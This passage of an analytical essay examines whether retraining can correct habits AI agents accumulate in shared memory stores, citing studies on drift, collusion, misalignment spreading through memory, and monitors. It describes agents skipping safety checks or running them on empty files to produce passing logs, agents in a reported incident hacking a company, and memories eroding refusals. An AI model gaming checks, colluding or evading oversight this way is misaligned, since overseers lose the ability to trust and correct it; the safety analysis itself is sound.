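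At a ratio of 40, close to what Perreault's data imply for human culture, agents would need to match the retraining within a day and a half. At a ratio of ten, they would need to match it within six days. Neither is obviously impossible in work that recurs often and has automatic tests, but no experiment has shown agents doing either.

A ratio of ten would be enough to make evaluations misleading. Between two releases, the agents would gain ten times as much from each other as from the new model, so a test of the model alone would miss about nine-tenths of the gains. A ratio of 100,000 would make the test only a little less informative.

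The gap would be much harder for a developer to manage at the higher ratio. If agents learn ten times faster than the developer retrains, the developer could examine their stores every six days instead of every 60 and see about as much change each time as one retraining brings. Automated tests can run that often, though METR's evaluations can't. At a ratio of 100,000, the developer would have to examine the stores every 52 seconds. This counts in Pope's favour, because ordinary remedies could still work at a modest ratio.

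However, Pope's own test for danger would not detect such a case. In a footnote to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he advises developers who fear they have accidentally copied evolution's mistake to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the main training process. Five hundred agents that each write 20 notes a day make 600,000 additions in 60 days, less than a thousandth of that number, and notes aren't parameters. The developers would find nothing, even if the notes had made the agents ten times as capable.

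Harm can occur even at a ratio below ten, because a single harmful note can do damage in a store that is growing slowly. In the steady-growth example, if one in a thousand of the 900,000 notes in the backlog is harmful, there are 900 such notes.

For a harmful finding, what matters is how soon agents act on it compared with how soon people understand and respond. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached a first common result within about four hours and shared findings for days. OpenAI took about ten days from the first message to trace the activity to its own agents, going by the dates in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai).

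Ten days is 60 times as long as four hours. This ratio comes from one incident and compares a first result with a full discovery, so it isn't an estimate of how fast agents accumulate knowledge in general. Slow detection also doesn't fully explain the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call looked into it and let the evaluation continue.

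## Whether retraining corrects what agents have accumulated

Tracing a problem to the right agents doesn't change what they will do next. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it again, and an optimist can argue that frequent retraining will keep accumulated knowledge under control. The argument has four premises:

1. Retraining comes before the backlog has grown enough to matter much.
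2. What agents have newly learned to do appears in the developer's training or tests.
3. The feedback there rewards the intended behaviour, and not just the appearance of it.
4. The corrected model still behaves well when it reads the old shared store.

For the agents that learned to skip a slow safety check, retraining solves the problem only if four conditions hold. The developer must see that agents are skipping the check, and retraining must come before a skipped check lets something serious through. The training must also teach the model to run the check properly, and the new model must keep running it after reading a note that advises against it. Someone who is 80% sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% sure that all four hold.

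### If Ev came back every 60 days

Some harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, happens too fast for retraining to prevent. An optimist can answer that emergencies call for monitoring and shutdowns, while retraining deals with habits that build up over weeks. For those habits, the time between retrainings matters a great deal, as the story of Ev, the designer who left humans alone for 100,000 years, helps to show.

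In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Ev is a demigod who wants each human to leave about as many descendants as circumstances allow. She can't make people want that directly, so she gives them drives that lead to it. Pain makes them avoid injury, and a taste for sugar makes them eat. The drives work in her tests, but when she returns, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but it keeps them indoors playing video games.

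Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each species after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Humans surprise her far more because they changed their own circumstances. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace defend her work by pointing out that humans aren't extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day settle the universe. He replies that nobody can say whether Ev, who is fictional, would be pleased, but that she would certainly be surprised, and that AI developers might not like their own surprises.

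Now suppose that Ev visits every 60 days, about 609,000 times in all. On almost every visit she would find the sex drive producing children much as she intended, and have no reason to change it. The flaw in her design would do little harm until contraception became reliable, and then she would learn of it within 60 days. Frequent visits limit how long this kind of failure lasts but don't prevent it. They help a great deal if the damage can be undone, but not if the first failure is a catastrophe.

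Short absences also make slow change harder to notice. If Ev compares each visit only with the last one, she will find the food slightly sweeter and see nothing wrong. To notice the change, she would have to compare the food with what she originally wanted. Even if she redesigned the drives of the next generation, those children would still grow up among their parents' recipes, books and pharmacies.

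Byrnes concedes that constant realignment would solve the problem of a sharp left turn, as he understands it, if the AIs had much the same concepts, abilities and ways of thinking as their supervisors at every step. Even then, the alignment method could fail for unrelated reasons. He doubts that AIs would stay that similar to their supervisors. He thinks people keep up with current models because people still select and develop many of the ideas themselves. An AI that ran a company would have to keep working things out in fields nobody had predicted, and its supervisors would face choices they had never considered.

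One reader objected that AI improves gradually. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, the reader argued, methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and developers can add whatever was missing. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, and that no outsider supplied better brains or new training. His reply fits agents with a shared store well, because they may learn a lot between one model and the next even if the two models differ little.

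### Getting the store into the test

Models will come across many findings in training without a store. Suppose a deployed agent discovers a shortcut once in 10,000 tasks. In a training run with a million attempts at similar tasks, the model should find it about 100 times, and each time the developer has a chance to penalise it. But a finding that took twenty agents to piece together, or that works only in one customer's payment system, may never come up in training.

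Tests will also miss it unless the agent can read a copy of a real memory store. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) worked out how to run such tests fairly in *Remembering More, Risking More*. Simply counting an agent's mistakes over time is misleading. When they ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

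The researchers therefore kept the questions the same and changed only the memory. An assistant for a medical practice or a university office worked through up to about 4,000 routine messages. Every 200 messages, they froze a copy of its memory and asked 40 fixed questions, once with the memory and once without. They counted a violation only if the answer with the memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe part came from something in the memory. In one example, an assistant put its stored notes about one diabetic patient into a reply to another.

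The violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% as the memory grew in designs that searched the whole memory broadly, but stayed at around 10% to 20% in a design that kept only recent messages. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot. The rates were lower on randomly chosen questions, but they also rose. Shuffling the order of the messages didn't remove the trend, so most of the effect came from how much the assistant had stored.

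This is good evidence that developers could meet the second premise by testing agents with copies of their stores, and that tests without the store give results that are too favourable. The method still depends on developers asking the right questions. A fixed set of questions about leaked patient records would not reveal that agents had started skipping a safety check.

### What training rewards

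If the developer notices agents skipping the check and penalises every job whose log shows no check, the model might learn to run the check properly, or it might learn to run it on an empty file, which takes a second and produces a log that looks right. Both habits earn the same reward, so more frequent training would not help the developer tell them apart.

Pope is more hopeful about training in general. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he compares eight alignment methods with eleven recent advances in capability and expects none of the 88 combinations to fail badly. For example, he expects training on people's judgments to work about as well after developers find a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The researchers behind the eleven advances weren't trying to keep the alignment methods working, so he thinks developers who did try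 could reduce the conflicts further. He didn't test the combinations himself but urges others to start.

Pope makes an exception for methods that examine a model's internal structure, because a new kind of network may need new ones. He also expects some trouble from retrieval, in which a model looks up text in an outside database as it writes. Training settings that worked before could stop working, and researchers would have one more component to track. Pope thinks ordinary engineering can deal with this. But agents that read from a shared store are also using retrieval, and they keep changing the store's contents after the engineers have finished.

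Another argument for optimism, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge as well as Pope, is that knowing what we want is easier than knowing how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a dangerous virus but firmly oppose making one. An AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to abilities nobody has yet. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's wish to be helpful survives repeated changes in how it understands the world, which is the point in dispute.

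Pope still worries more about AIs that refine their own training data. He thinks the risk is manageable, partly because models already learn from an enormous variety of internet text, and current methods wouldn't work at all if a small part of that text could easily ruin alignment. He is less sure about the longer-term, indirect effects of training new models on what earlier models wrote.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found some support for that worry. Models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems all became less safe on standard tests, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the process for 200 training steps and tested the model every ten, its safety declined gradually. A different agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously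 refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

The researchers then tried to repair one of the coding models with a short round of safety training. The share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This discouraging result is the closest thing here to a direct test of whether retraining corrects drift. But the repair was deliberately light, and the model was small, with 7 billion weights, and had started as a base model, which normally has little alignment training to lose. A leading company would put far more effort into the repair, so the experiment mainly shows that a little safety training at the end may not be enough.

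### When a trained model reads a record of what worked

The fourth premise concerns what happens after a successful correction. According to Pope, evolution is a poor guide to this because each human brain starts learning afresh, which makes a modern person a newly trained system with different experiences. By contrast, a retrained model that opens an old store has already been trained and is reading new text. Researchers can test that case directly.

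In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool when solving mathematics problems. One version learned from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO), and another learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a bonus for using the tool. The researchers then had the models solve easy problems without updating their weights. When each model moved on to hard problems, its prompt still contained a record of its earlier actions and rewards.

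Using the tool reduced the score by 0.5 points. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 points on a hard one, so the tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 percentage points on a hard one. After a run of easy problems, the models learned to work without the tool, and they kept doing so on problems where it was worth using. A note that a safety check never finds anything could mislead agents in the same way if it was based mostly on simple jobs.

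Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through real software problems for three rounds, saving strategies from its work, and then asked it to write harmful code with and without those strategies. In a separate experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise several steps of coding work and settled on making three attempts and combining them. Although this method looks harmless, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

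| What changed while the weights stayed fixed | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads strategies saved from coding work (Shao and colleagues) | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Coding workflow becomes three attempts and a combining step (Shao and colleagues) | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Untrained model reads its record of easy problems (Han and colleagues) | Uses the tool on hard problems | 45.2% | 24.8% |
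| DPO model reads its record of easy problems (Han and colleagues) | Uses the tool on hard problems | 59.2% | 28.7% |
| GRPO model reads its record of easy problems (Han and colleagues) | Uses the tool on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |

Training raised tool use by 12 to 14 percentage points when the models had no record to read. After five rounds of easy problems, the record had cancelled most or all of this gain. The DPO model was only 4 points ahead of the untrained model, and the GRPO model was 8 points behind it. Both trained models also got fewer hard problems right than before, so the change did not help them earn points.

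In the table's comparisons, the agents without memory read less text, so some of the change may come from the extra length rather than the content. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the control group neutral memories. The other agents had memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, and did tasks where those preferences should not have applied. The results show that a memory's content can matter a great deal. Across eight models, the agents with personality memories chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories.

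The length of an agent's store also matters. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents a saved procedure that could expose passwords, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about routine work. The agents exposed the passwords more often as notes were added, and none remarked on the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable replacement model might therefore be less affected by an old store, but still not immune to it.

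Tools that agents make for themselves can also carry risks into later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking a file, in which they might write and save a tool. The next task was similar but needed more care, for instance because the file might have been built to overwrite part of the system. On average, the agents handled this second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The study had no comparison group without saved tools, so we can't tell how much of this came from reusing tools.

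Experience doesn't always weaken alignment. Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents play a game in which colluding was rewarded only if enough agents joined in. Training had made the agents reluctant to collude. Collusion spread over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but when six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a bargaining game, agents trained with DPO kept to their assigned roles through all six rounds, while agents without that training drifted from theirs. What agents learn from a shared record depends on which behaviour their environment rewarded, and in some environments that will be good behaviour.

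The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable through the test at conversation 50 but had collapsed by the test at conversation 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

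### A new model with the old one's habits

None of those experiments replaced the model partway through. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, did, using chains of shopping, travel-planning and web-search jobs in which later jobs depended on earlier ones. One model did the first part of each chain, and a second model took over with the complete record of its work. The researchers measured how far the second model's habits moved towards those of the first:

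shift = (habit after the swap − new model's own habit) / (old model's habit − new model's own habit)

A shift of 0 means the old model's record made no difference to the new model, and 1 means the new model behaved just like the old one. For example, if the new model normally searches with eight words and the old model used four, but the new model uses five after reading the old model's record, the shift is 0.75.

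When a larger model took over shopping from a smaller one, it mentioned checking its work much less than usual, and its attention to the budget fell nearly to the smaller model's level. It also completed fewer jobs than it would have with its own record. This held even when both records contained the same successes and failures, so the smaller model's mistakes weren't the only cause, and the larger model seems to have copied its way of working. Choi and colleagues measured habits and success, not safety, but a capable model that checks less because its predecessor did is very close to the failure that the fourth premise rules out.

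Good habits can pass between models too. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), researchers developed a package of stored skills with one mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to others. A package for customer service consisted mainly of reminders about what to verify and when a job was unfinished. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 15.6 percentage points higher on a test of retail service, but only one point higher on a similar test about airlines, where it was already scoring close to 90%. A developer could use such a store to spread careful habits without waiting for the next model.

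Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that goals from agents they had deliberately misaligned could pass through memory to more capable models. Auditing the memory reduced this from 71% to 34% of runs in their main comparison. None of these studies trained a model against a particular habit and then gave it a memory store in which earlier agents had recommended that habit. The most important form of the fourth premise therefore remains untested, although the related evidence mostly counts against it.

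Before switching models, a developer or customer could at least check how well the agent's stored memory works with the new one. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends comparing ways of storing memory under the same change of model, and warns that good accuracy on the first day doesn't show that a store will survive the next upgrade. The advice is about accuracy, but testers could also ask the new model safety questions with the old store attached.

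### Correcting the store itself

If the error is in a stored note, deleting the note is usually quicker than retraining. But by the time somebody finds it, other agents may have copied the advice into their own notes. If there are 12 copies and a search finds each one 90% of the time, the chance of finding them all is only 28%.

Wiping the whole store would remove the copies, along with everything useful. Keeping only recent material is a milder version of this, and it kept violations low in experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. But it also prevents most of the accumulation that the store is meant to allow.

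Summaries can preserve facts and leave out the old model's way of working. When Choi and colleagues summarised a small model's record before a larger one took over, the larger model's average score rose from 23.7 to 29.9, although it still did worse than with its own record. When a small model took over from a larger one, summarising lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7, because the summaries lost good examples, useful facts or both. The researchers therefore suggest summarising only the weaker model's record and leaving the stronger model's intact.

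Summarising can also introduce errors. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a memory contained one email offering £15,000 in severance pay and another offering £25,000. The software condensed them into a range for all European staff, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which repeated rewriting turns a user's mild preference into a strong one. It proposes periodically checking the working memory against a permanent record that agents can't change. Liu's experiments with short notes also favoured keeping the full record.

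Another quick remedy is to tell agents not to trust their stored memories too much. When Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of what it had lost. A warning to check outside software for hidden dangers worked better. It raised one model's refusal rate for software containing malicious code from 7% to 69%, though the model still accepted nearly a third of the dangerous packages.

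Developers can also check memories when an agent looks them up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved notes, then predicts whether the answer will be unsafe before the agent writes it. If so, the software can drop the suspect notes or have the agent answer without any memory. The monitor caught 97% to 98% of violations, but its overall scores imply that only about 40% to 54% of its alarms were correct. False alarms do little harm, because the agent just loses a few notes for one answer.

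*DriftGuard* (2026) tries to identify, while the agent is running, which memory caused a change in its behaviour. According to the paper, this adds about as much overhead as a simple safety filter. If it works outside the laboratory, it would help with the slowest part of correcting a memory store, which is finding the note that needs correcting among thousands.

Cleaning the agents' stored notes also matters for training, because a developer that trains its next model on agents' logs may teach that model the habit it wants to remove. Pope feared this could happen when AIs refine their own data. It would be safer to remove or label the bad examples before finalizing the training data. Once the new model has learned the habit, deleting the note won't remove it from the weights.

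Deleting a note doesn't change the model that wrote it. In the earlier example of 500 agents and a rare shortcut, the chance that at least one agent rediscovers the shortcut would still be 63% each day. Training that made the discovery ten times rarer would reduce that chance to about 10%. The developer would still need someone to watch the store, but would have to delete the same note about once every ten days instead of most days.
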